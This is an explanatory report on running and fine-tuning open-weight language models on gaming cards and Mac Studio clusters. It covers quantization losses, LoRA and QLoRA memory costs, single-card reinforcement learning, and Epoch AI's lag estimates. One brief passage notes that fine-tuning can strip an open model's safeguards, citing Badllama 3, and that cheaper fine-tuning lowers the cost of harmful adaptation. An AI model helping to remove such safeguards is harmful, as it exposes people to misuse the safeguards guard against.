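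| Version | File size | Average bits per weight | Result against the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 29 GB | 8.6 | No clear loss on science or instructions; multi-step tasks not tested |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | 5.0 | No clear loss on any of the three |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | 3.2 | Same on instructions, slightly worse on science, noticeably worse on multi-step tasks |
| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | Close to random guessing on science |

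Each of the 89 tasks is worth more than a percentage point, and chance can easily move the score by several points, so a small loss at 4 bits could have gone unnoticed. Migdał reserved room for 98,000 tokens in the multi-step tasks, well short of the model's maximum, so the results do not establish how well a 4-bit version handles very long texts.

ByteShape, which sells compression technology, tested 32 versions of the same model from five makers, including itself. Its own versions scored well, as expected, but the whole set shows where quality starts to fall. Versions with 5 to 6 bits per weight kept about 99% of the 16-bit model's combined score, and those close to 4 bits kept 96 to 99.6%. Around 3 bits the range was 91 to 99%, and around 2.5 bits it was 80 to 93%. There is some noise in these scores, since one of Unsloth's files with 4.8 bits per weight kept 97%, while a smaller one with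 4.1 bits kept 99%. The range at the low end is too wide to dismiss as noise, and suggests that the rounding method matters more with fewer bits.

Compression erodes a model's factual knowledge sooner than its reasoning. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B on 1,400 trivia questions at seven levels of difficulty. Versions above 20 GB did as well as the original. Scores dropped among the 3-bit versions and fell further at 2 bits, with the most obscure facts lost first. By contrast, The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running AI cheaply, found that Qwen3.5's scores on an easy math test stayed roughly stable even at 2 bits. A heavily compressed model can therefore seem fine in casual use and still get the details of a little-known software package wrong. Migdał suggests giving such a model searchable documentation.

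Small errors have more chances to matter in long tasks. If a compressed model picks the same next token as the original 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will match 32 tokens in a row only about half the time. Most differences harmlessly change the wording, but one can introduce a mistake in logic or end the answer too early. Unsloth's 1-bit file picks the same token only about 72% of the time, and at that rate even ten matches in a row would be rare. This may be why longer reasoning made the 1-bit model's science answers worse. The 2-bit version needed about a quarter more tokens than the original on multi-step tasks that both solved, which cancels part of its speed advantage.

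A 16 GB card is now enough for nearly all of this model's measured ability. ByteShape's best version takes up 13.1 GB, which leaves room for roughly 32,000 tokens of text, and it kept 99.6% of the combined score. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* gives a similar requirement of 12 to 14 GB for 3-bit versions and 16 to 19 GB for 4-bit ones, not counting the extra memory needed for long texts. Perhaps 41 million gaming cards have 16 GB, and some others have more. Many of these cards are older than the models they run. Osman still uses RTX 3090s, which are 24 GB cards from 2020. They once ran Llama 2, and a single one now runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

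## Fine-tuning a language model on one gaming card

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change what it does. Someone might fine-tune an open-weight model on a few thousand sample conversations to make it answer in a certain style, or on problems of one type to make it better at solving them. The ordinary method takes about eight times as much memory as the model's 16-bit weights. Most people who fine-tune on a gaming card therefore leave the model's own weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

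### Sixteen bytes per weight

A card running a model has to hold the weights and the key-value cache. Training also requires a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Adam, the usual training method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight. These averages are part of the optimizer state.

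The other part is a 32-bit copy of the weights. Training moves each weight in tiny steps, and 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register many of them. In one common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 would change nothing. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, adds up the total:

| What the card holds | Bytes per weight | For 7 billion weights |
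|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B would need 432 GB of memory, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Training also has to store each layer's intermediate results until backpropagation reaches that layer. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) reports that discarding most of these results and recomputing them later saves over 80% of the memory they use but requires about 30% more arithmetic.

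Yang and Wen's system trains all the weights on one gaming card by keeping most of the 16 bytes per weight in the computer's ordinary memory. It loads the layers onto the card one at a time, and while the card computes one layer's gradients, the main processor updates the layer the card has just finished. Offloading slows training less than it slows text generation, because each fetched layer processes thousands of tokens instead of one, so the arithmetic can take longer than the transfer. With batches of 32 texts, an RTX 4090 spent 340 milliseconds on the backward step for part of a 14-billion-weight model, while sending the gradients out and updating the weights took 220 milliseconds.

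A PC with an RTX 4090 and 256 GB of ordinary memory could train models of up to 24 billion weights this way at nearly full speed. Using fast disks as well, it could train models of up to 90 billion weights, but more slowly. *MegaTrain* (2026) applies the same idea to models with more than 100 billion weights on a single GPU. But 256 GB is about the most memory a consumer PC can take, and few gaming PCs have close to that much.

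### Training a small correction

The more common solution is the low-rank adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, often between 8 and 64. Most programs also multiply BA by a constant. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 4), the correction to a two-by-two matrix has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both rows are multiples of A, so they can't change independently. A higher rank allows more independent changes, and Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning needs only a few.

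An adapter has r × (d + k) weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million weights
- adapter of rank 16: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many

Rank-16 adapters on every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B have about 42 million weights, which take up 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen model needs only 16 GB for its 16-bit weights, so the total is about 17 GB plus intermediate results, instead of the 128 GB needed to train all the model's weights.

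B starts as all zeros and A as random numbers, so at first the correction is zero and the model behaves as before. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, which doesn't slow the model, or keep the adapter as a separate file. Hu and colleagues produced a 35 MB adapter file for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 GB.

Adapters save much less arithmetic than memory. Ordinary training does three multiplications for each matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to compute the matrix's own gradients. Adapters avoid almost all of the third, but the error still has to pass back through the frozen weights, so about two-thirds of the work remains.

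With plain 16-bit adapters, the frozen weights quickly fill a gaming card's memory as models get larger. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026), which trained models to operate software, needed only one RTX 4090 for models with 2 and 4 billion weights, but two cards for models with 8 billion. At the low end, *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) used an RTX 4060 with 8 GB of memory to train adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

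### QLoRA, 2023

QLoRA stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each and converts them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, as programs do when they run a quantized model. Training adjusts only the adapters, which stay at 16 bits because 4 bits are far too coarse for training steps.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a 4-bit format in which each of the 16 codes represents a roughly equal share of the weights. The method also compresses the scale factors from 0.5 to 0.13 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion weights. If a long text would exceed the card's memory, the program temporarily moves optimizer state to the computer's main memory. Together with the adapters, these measures cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB.

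The researchers used the method to train the Guanaco chatbots on about 9,000 examples from a public collection of conversations. The version with 33 billion weights took less than 12 hours to train on one consumer card with 24 GB of memory. The largest, with 65 billion, took 24 hours on a professional card with 48 GB. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions and gave the two models 97.8% and 99.3% of the score of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The margin of error was more than plus or minus 4 points. Human raters ranked both models above ChatGPT but well below GPT-4.

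The models had learned to answer like an assistant, but they knew no more than before. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, most of the Guanaco models scored slightly lower than the models they started from. Of the eight training datasets that Dettmers and colleagues tried, the best for MMLU was FLAN v2, a large collection of language tasks:

| Weights | MMLU before fine-tuning | Guanaco | Trained on FLAN v2 |
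|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.1% | 36.6% | 44.5% |
| 13 billion | 46.9% | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| 33 billion | 57.8% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| 65 billion | 63.4% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

Even the models fine-tuned on FLAN v2 never matched the next larger model that had not been fine-tuned, and the benefit was close to zero at 65 billion weights. They were also poor chatbots, with the 33-billion-weight model getting only 38% of ChatGPT's score.

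These models are long out of date, but the same memory calculation still applies. In QLoRA's format, the weights of Qwen3.8-27B would take about 14 GB, which leaves some room on a 24 GB card for adapters and intermediate results.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. This required putting them on all the layers, not only the attention layers as Hu and colleagues had done, and using a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning. Adapters did worse than full fine-tuning with very large batches and when the dataset held more information than they could store.

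The 42 million weights of a rank-16 adapter could memorize roughly 84 million tokens at most. This estimate assumes that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, as earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found, and that ordinary text contains around 1 bit per token that a model can't predict. Learning a general pattern takes less capacity than memorizing every example, so a few thousand conversations fit easily, but a library of several billion tokens would still be too large.

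Other results are less favorable to adapters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, including one in which adapters averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 language tasks. In another, which trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning both when the model learned from instructions with answers and when it continued its original training on large amounts of text. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instructions but not for continued training. The review also cites a finding that earlier reports of equal performance often used the same test questions to choose the best version of a model and to score it.

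Poor settings may explain some of the gaps between adapters and full fine-tuning on small datasets, since adapters are more sensitive to the learning rate. The shortfall on large amounts of new text is undisputed, and Thinking Machines accepts it too. That shortfall matters to home users mainly if they want to teach a model a large new body of knowledge.

LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a model with an adapter stays closer to what it originally learned, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. An adapter can therefore be an advantage for someone who wants a new style without losing other abilities.

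### Reinforcement learning with one card

In the fine-tuning described so far, the model imitates written examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. This is probably because a right-or-wrong score provides only about one bit of information per answer. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gave at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights.

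In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed nearly everything about the adapters in advance and trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. This raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers by having the model imitate written solutions raised the score to only 83%.

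The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88% that another group measured for the same model before fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from how they posed the problems or read the answers. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six math tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it changed all 7.6 billion weights. Thirteen numbers can store almost no mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

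In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for a model of 1.5 billion weights on two L40S cards, which are data-center cards rather than gaming cards. The training cost about $8, or roughly eight GPU-hours at the rental price they paid. The model went from 7 to 13 correct answers on the 30 problems of a 2024 US math competition. That is a small test, and the result comes from the best of several versions saved during training.

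In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) used a single gaming card, an RTX 5090, to train rank-64 adapters on 4-bit versions of four models with 4 to 8 billion weights each. The 1,920 training problems required finding the best explanation of incomplete evidence. On 11 tasks not used in training, scores rose by an average of 7.4 points. The largest gain was on murder mysteries, where one model improved from 26% to 57%.

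The card did not do all the computation, because a model with 120 billion weights, running elsewhere, judged the reasoning and supplied part of each training score. When training rewarded only correct answers, which needed no outside judge, the average gain was still 4.7 points, and the same model, fine-tuned this way, reached 56% on the murder mysteries.

The results depended on the choice of training problems. When Salimi and colleagues repeated the right-or-wrong training on two of the models with general reasoning problems, the models' average scores fell by 0.8 and 1.7 points. Training by imitating written solutions to the original problems didn't help either. One card was enough to improve a particular kind of reasoning and help somewhat with related tasks, but more training didn't always make a model better.

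### New skills and general ability

Fine-tuning can make a small model better than a larger one at a narrow skill. Morris and colleagues trained just 252 numbers and raised the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's average on the math tests to 45%, above the 40.3% that the 7-billion-weight model scored without this training. They cite other research which found that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities a model already has. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that their adapter quickly teaches the model a useful format for its reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely unchanged.

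Changing a model's behavior, including in harmful ways, may take little new knowledge. Further training can remove an open model's safeguards, as *Badllama 3* (2024) reported for Meta's Llama 3. *AQLoRA* (2026) presents a faster way to fine-tune on older and smaller cards, and notes that cheaper fine-tuning also makes harmful adaptation cheaper.

None of these experiments raised a model's general ability to the level of frontier models. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and many of the scores remained low. Salimi and colleagues' best model answered 49% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, up from 42%.

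Offloading can overcome the memory limit, but large-scale training would still take too long. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1 on one RTX 5090 would take about 600 years.

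## Running very large models on Apple's Mac Studio

Apple's Mac Studio is a desktop computer less than 8 inches wide that can run models many times larger than a gaming card can hold. Apple announced the current version on August 25, 2026. With the top chip, the M5 Ultra, it comes with up to 512 GB of memory, 16 times as much as an RTX 5090, and reads it at 1.2 trillion bytes per second, according to Apple (2026).

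The 512 GB version has been hard to get. Apple promised it for late October without naming a price, but on October 15, Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, expected it at the end of the year. M5 Ultra machines with less memory went on sale on September 22. The cheapest has 96 GB and costs $5,499, according to GamerTech's *Apple's Mac Studio Gets M5 Max and M5 Ultra Chips* (2026). One with 256 GB and 4 terabytes of storage costs $12,299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*.

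Few people, if any, are likely to have the new M5 Ultra Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory yet. Memory chips were scarce, and in May the programmer antirez doubted that Apple would release an M5 Ultra model. On November 10, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks, which meant delivery in February 2027. Some people do own the previous M3 Ultra model, which also came with up to 512 GB.

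### One pool of memory

When a model is too large for a gaming PC's graphics card, the PC has to keep part of it in much slower ordinary memory. In Apple's chips, the processor and the graphics unit share a single pool, called unified memory, so the graphics unit can read the whole model at full speed. The owner also doesn't have to decide which layers to keep in which memory.

Matching 512 GB with H100s would take seven of them, which would cost about $215,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The Mac's memory is only about a third as fast as an H100's, but that is fast enough for one person. Nvidia sells a small desktop machine with unified memory too, the DGX Spark, which has 128 GB but much lower bandwidth. Bandwidth divided by the size of the weights gives each machine's highest possible writing speed:

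| | DGX Spark | M5 Ultra Mac | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 96 to 512 GB | 32 GB |
| Bandwidth, GB per second | 273 | 1,200 | 1,792 |
| Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits (17 GB) | 16 tokens/s | 71 tokens/s | 105 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits (54 GB) | 5 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 at 8 bits (128 GB) | does not fit | 9 tokens/s | does not fit |

Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, compared a 256 GB Mac with a gaming PC and found that the PC's RTX 5090 was still faster for models that fit on the card, because of its higher memory bandwidth. The Mac has the advantage for models that exceed the card's 32 GB of memory. Even so, a large dense model such as Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion weights, runs slowly on the Mac. Mixture-of-experts models suit the Mac much better because they read only a small part of their weights for each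 token.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) compares the M5 Ultra with the M3 Ultra on Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 8 bits, with texts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. The M5 Ultra processed prompts up to 4.6 times as fast but generated answers only 1.6 times as fast. Apple added dedicated matrix-multiplication units to each graphics core, which speed up prompt processing, but increased memory bandwidth by only about half.

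Forecasts of writing speed are too high when they use the M5 Ultra's fourfold gain in arithmetic. *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* (Viticci, 2026) reported that an M3 Ultra wrote 35 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, and multiplied this by four to forecast more than 120 for the M5 Ultra. The gain in writing speed that Apple measured would give only about 56 tokens per second.

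Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reports both speeds for the M5 Max, which has half as many graphics cores and half as much bandwidth as the M5 Ultra. The comparison is with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as an RTX 5090. Both ran a model with 120 billion weights:

| Text length | Machine | Reading, tokens per second | Writing, tokens per second |
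|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | M5 Max | 2,710 | 76 |
| 16,000 tokens | RTX Pro 6000 | 5,721 | 193 |
| 32,000 tokens | M5 Max | 2,537 | 65 |
| 32,000 tokens | RTX Pro 6000 | 5,000 | 179 |

The card generated text 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast as the M5 Max, close to its 2.9-fold advantage in memory bandwidth. An M5 Ultra could at best double the M5 Max's speeds, which would make it nearly as fast as the card at processing prompts but still slower at generating text.

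Reading speed matters most when a model works as an agent, because it keeps taking in files and command output. According to antirez, an M5 Max laptop with 128 GB of memory running a 2-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads about 500 tokens per second and writes 35 to 40. At that reading speed, a 65,000-token prompt takes more than two minutes to read.

Older Macs processed prompts slowly. Tom's Hardware found that a Mac Studio with the M4 Max chip generated text faster than the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, but took longer to process prompts. In its test with a long prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the GB10 finished much sooner and used less energy. The M5 Ultra does arithmetic far faster than the M4 Max and has more than four times the GB10's memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's September review rates it faster overall than the DGX Spark.

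The two machines can also divide the work. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes how EXO Labs connected a DGX Spark to an M3 Ultra Mac, so that the Spark processed the prompt and the Mac generated the answer. This gave a 2.8-fold speedup with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and a model of 8 billion weights.

### Meta's model for two Macs

On October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them per token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, using two M5 Ultra Macs. Meta tested it on long jobs without outside servers. The model fixed bugs and added features in an iPhone app, and operated a video editor, going through footage frame by frame to pick the best moments.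 Many developers can use it for free, though the license limits commercial use.

At 16 bits, the weights would take up more than 1.6 terabytes. The 4-bit version takes about 493 GB, according to Apple. With the memory needed for intermediate results, that is slightly too much for a 512 GB Mac. Two 512 GB Macs would have plenty of room, but nobody could buy that configuration with the M5 Ultra on release day. Four Macs with 256 GB each could hold the model. Voorhees puts the price of one with 2 terabytes of storage at over $11,000, so four would cost more than $44,000. Almost no household would spend that much on a computer, but a small company could afford it.

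### Splitting a model between machines

The simplest way to split a model between two Macs is by layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first Mac runs the first half of the layers and sends the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the second Mac, which runs the rest. This lets a larger model fit but doesn't generate a single answer any faster, because the second Mac has to wait for the first. Generating each token with Muse Spark Open requires reading about 25 GB of 4-bit weights, which takes 21 milliseconds at 1.2 trillion bytes per second, whether one Mac reads them all or two Macs each read half in turn. This limits the speed to about 47 tokens per second.

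The alternative, tensor parallelism, splits every layer across the Macs. Each Mac holds part of every weight matrix, and all the Macs work on the same token at once. Four Macs could then read the 25 GB in about 5 milliseconds. But no machine has the complete output of a layer, so the Macs must combine their results repeatedly for every token.

The messages are small. A list of 7,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 14 kilobytes, which a Thunderbolt 5 cable can carry in about a microsecond at its top speed of 120 gigabits per second. The delay before each message arrives matters far more than the cable's speed. With an ordinary network connection, data passes through the operating system and the main processor at both ends. Since version 26.2, macOS has supported remote direct memory access (RDMA) over Thunderbolt 5, which moves data directly from one Mac's memory to another's.

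Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that this cut the delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50. If a model has 60 layers and the Macs combine their results twice per layer, they do so 120 times per token. The delays then add 36 milliseconds per token at 300 microseconds each, or 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each. Over a home internet connection with a 20-millisecond delay, they would add 2.4 seconds per token, so splitting layers this way is practical only when the Macs are close together.

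In practice, the effect was even larger than this arithmetic suggests. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes four M3 Ultra Macs running Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. They generated 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with direct memory access, which is 160 milliseconds less per token. Combining results among four machines can take several messages in sequence, which multiplies the delay.

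Setting up such a cluster takes some technical knowledge but no special equipment. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a video for developers, shows how to connect the Macs with cables, turn on direct memory access in each one's settings, and start the model with one command. MLX is Apple's free software for running and training models. The video also shows four M3 Ultras running Kimi 2.6, another model with a trillion weights, which takes about a terabyte of memory at 8 bits per weight.

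### How speed changes with more Macs

Adding machines increases speed, but each one adds less than the last. EXO Labs' free program for linking computers, exo, gives a speedup of 1.8 times on two machines and 3.2 times on four, according to Daniliants in *exo*. In Apple's video, four M3 Ultras running Qwen3.6-27B generated text nearly three times as fast as one did, and Apple advertises up to the same gain for four M5 Ultras. As the cluster grows, each Mac has fewer weights to read, but the Macs still have to exchange data the same number of times per token.

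These delays are clearest with Muse Spark Open. Four M5 Ultras generated 36.7 tokens per second with a context of 8,192 tokens, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), a Korean report on Apple's tests. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, they could generate nearly 190 tokens per second, so they spent less than a fifth of the time fetching weights. Communication between the machines and the overhead of running each layer probably account for much of the rest. KMUG reports that four Macs were considerably faster than two, both at producing the first token and at generating the text after it.

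The wiring also limits the size of a cluster. Delays are shortest when every Mac has a direct cable to every other. Each machine has six Thunderbolt ports, so at most seven can be linked this way. Larger groups can form a ring, in which messages pass through the machines in between and take longer.

Linked Macs can also fine-tune a model. Each Mac keeps a full copy, processes different examples, and averages its gradients with those of the others. Apple trained adapters for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights at about 180 tokens per second on one M3 Ultra and about 600 on four. At the higher speed, training on a million tokens takes 28 minutes and training on a billion would take 19 days, so the cluster is useful for adapting a model but far too slow to train a large one from scratch.

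### The cost for one user and for a hundred

A million words is about 1.33 million tokens. At 36.7 tokens per second, four Macs running Muse Spark Open need ten hours to write that much. Suppose they cost $44,000, last three years, and each draw 300 watts, the peak that Apple measured with smaller models. With electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million words cost:

- $19 if the Macs write day and night, of which electricity is $2
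- $205 if one person has them write for two hours a day

Nearly all of the second figure is the price of hardware that sits idle 22 hours a day. Viticci concedes that a buyer could pay for Anthropic's most expensive subscription for several years, get better performance, and still save money. Privacy and freedom from a provider's control are stronger reasons to own such a machine than cost.

Sharing the Macs would spread the cost, but it would also remove much of the benefit of a mixture of experts. One person's token needs about 5% of the weights. Different people's tokens use different experts, and if a hundred tokens each need a random 5% of the weights, together they need about 99%. The four Macs would then have to read almost all of the 493 GB for every round of tokens. That takes at least 103 milliseconds, compared with 5 for one person, which limits each person to about 10 tokens per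 second. If all hundred got that speed, a million words would cost about 70 cents. These figures are calculated for ideal conditions, because Apple's benchmark runs only one request at a time and doesn't measure shared use.

The 70 cents also leaves out the time needed to read prompts, and here the Mac compares worst with data-center chips. The M3 Ultra does about 28 trillion operations per second, and Apple rates the M5 Ultra at up to 4.3 times as much for AI, or about 120 trillion. That is an eighth of an H100-equivalent. Dividing by price shows what each buyer gets for $1,000:

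| Per $1,000 | M5 Ultra Mac with 256 GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 21 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 98 GB per second | 109 GB per second |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 10 trillion operations per second | 32 trillion operations per second |

The H100 also needs a server, while the Mac is a complete computer. Per dollar, the Mac provides eight times as much memory as the H100 and about the same bandwidth, which suits a single user. The H100 provides three times as much arithmetic per dollar, which benefits a company serving many customers.

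The four Macs take at least 1.4 seconds to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens. If a hundred people each send one at the same time, the last has to wait at least 140 seconds for the first word of the reply. Eight H100s, enough to hold the same model, could process all hundred prompts in less than 9 seconds. Each user also needs a separate key-value cache. Even for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, a hundred caches of 65,536 tokens each would take up 430 GB.

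A group of Macs is therefore poorly suited to running a commercial AI service, but it can give one person or a small office private use of a very large model. The four Macs that run Muse Spark Open total only about half an H100-equivalent, so they would barely count toward a treaty limit set in that unit.

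## Epoch AI's measurements of how far home-run models trail the frontier

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on one gaming card match the test scores of the world's best models about 6 to 12 months later. The limited evidence from 2026 fits this estimate. The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune small models to well-known tests. Having a model also doesn't give someone the hardware to run thousands of copies of it.

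### Which models fit on one card

Epoch AI counted a model only if a 4-bit version fit entirely in the memory of the best gaming card of the time. For a model with 27 billion weights, the calculation was:

14.6 GB of weights + 7.1 GB of key-value cache + 2.1 GB for other software = 23.8 GB

This just fits in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory. The study limited models to 28 billion weights while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it.

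The limit is stricter than necessary for some newer models. The 7.1 GB cache holds about 8,000 tokens at 8 bits per number, while Qwen3.8-27B needs less than 0.3 GB for the same text. With such a compact cache, an RTX 5090 could hold a model with more than 50 billion weights. The limit also excludes larger models that run partly from ordinary memory. Epoch AI expects including slower or more heavily compressed models to shorten the lag modestly.

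### From test scores to months

The study used four measures of ability. For each one, Somala and Emberson drew a straight line through the scores of the best home-size models, plotted by release date, and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
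| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU knowledge test | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

Comparing a single pair of models gives a similar result. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, a little over seven months earlier. By July the best model, xAI's Grok 4, had reached 87%.

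The 12.4-month lag on LM Arena is an average over about two years, during which the gap was closing. Home-size models gained 125 points a year, while frontier models gained 80. The best home-size model of July 2025 scored 1,382, a level o1 had passed about eight months earlier. The other three results agree closely, but they are not independent, because one of them, the combined index, includes the other two tests.

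### Home-run models in 2026

Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.2% on GPQA Diamond in August 2026, and its 4-bit version does about as well. A year earlier, no model in Epoch AI's data had scored above 87%, so the lag on this test was at most about a year.

GPQA Diamond leaves little room for improvement above 89%, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is more useful. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in February 2026 and fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives its hosted version an ECI score of 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the frontier, which puts the Qwen model about 11 months behind.

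That figure is rough, because the margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151. The frontier was at about 141 in December 2024 and just under 151 in August 2025, so the lag could be from about 6 to 14 months. The distance to the leader suggests a similar figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month as the Qwen model, scored 156.6, almost 12 points higher. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about ten months of progress.

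### Open-weight models of any size

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier, but most are far too large for a gaming card. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average lag for the year so far at four months, or 8 points on the index.

The difference between the October and May figures isn't good evidence that the gap is widening. Before rounding, the October average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the two studies calculated the gap differently. The earlier one measured the distance between the two frontiers at each level of ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the later one identified the best open model available and the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better. Both counted a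 statistical tie as catching up. If the open model had to have the higher score, the May figure would rise from four months to six.

The open-weight lag measures how long developers take to match a closed model and publish the weights. The home lag also includes the time it takes to get the same ability into a much smaller model. In February 2026 these two parts looked roughly like this:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed: 156.6
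- Kimi K2.5, open-weight, about a trillion weights: 148.2
- Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, open-weight, fits on one gaming card: 144.9

The closed model scored 12 points above the small open model. It scored about 8 points above the large open model, which scored only about 3 points above the small one. The margins of error are wider than 3 points, so how much the smaller size lowers the score is uncertain. The frontier advances 3 points in a little under three months.

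The longer lag applies to someone with a gaming PC, and the shorter one applies to a company that rents a server or a wealthy enthusiast with several Mac Studios, because either can run the largest open models.

### Tests that developers can't train for

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar questions, without improving its other work as much. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned this way, so their real lag may be somewhat longer.

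Ihle (2026) compared open and closed models of all sizes on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, which keep their questions secret. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also reports that they are very far behind on a few unusual tests, including WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but still describes the leading Chinese models as strong.

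Some of the extra gap could come from how people run the tests. Outside companies that host open models sometimes compress them, which can lower their scores. But tuning could plausibly explain much of the gap. If tuning affects home-size models equally, their lags of 6 to 7 months on the three fixed benchmarks would become 11 to 13 months.

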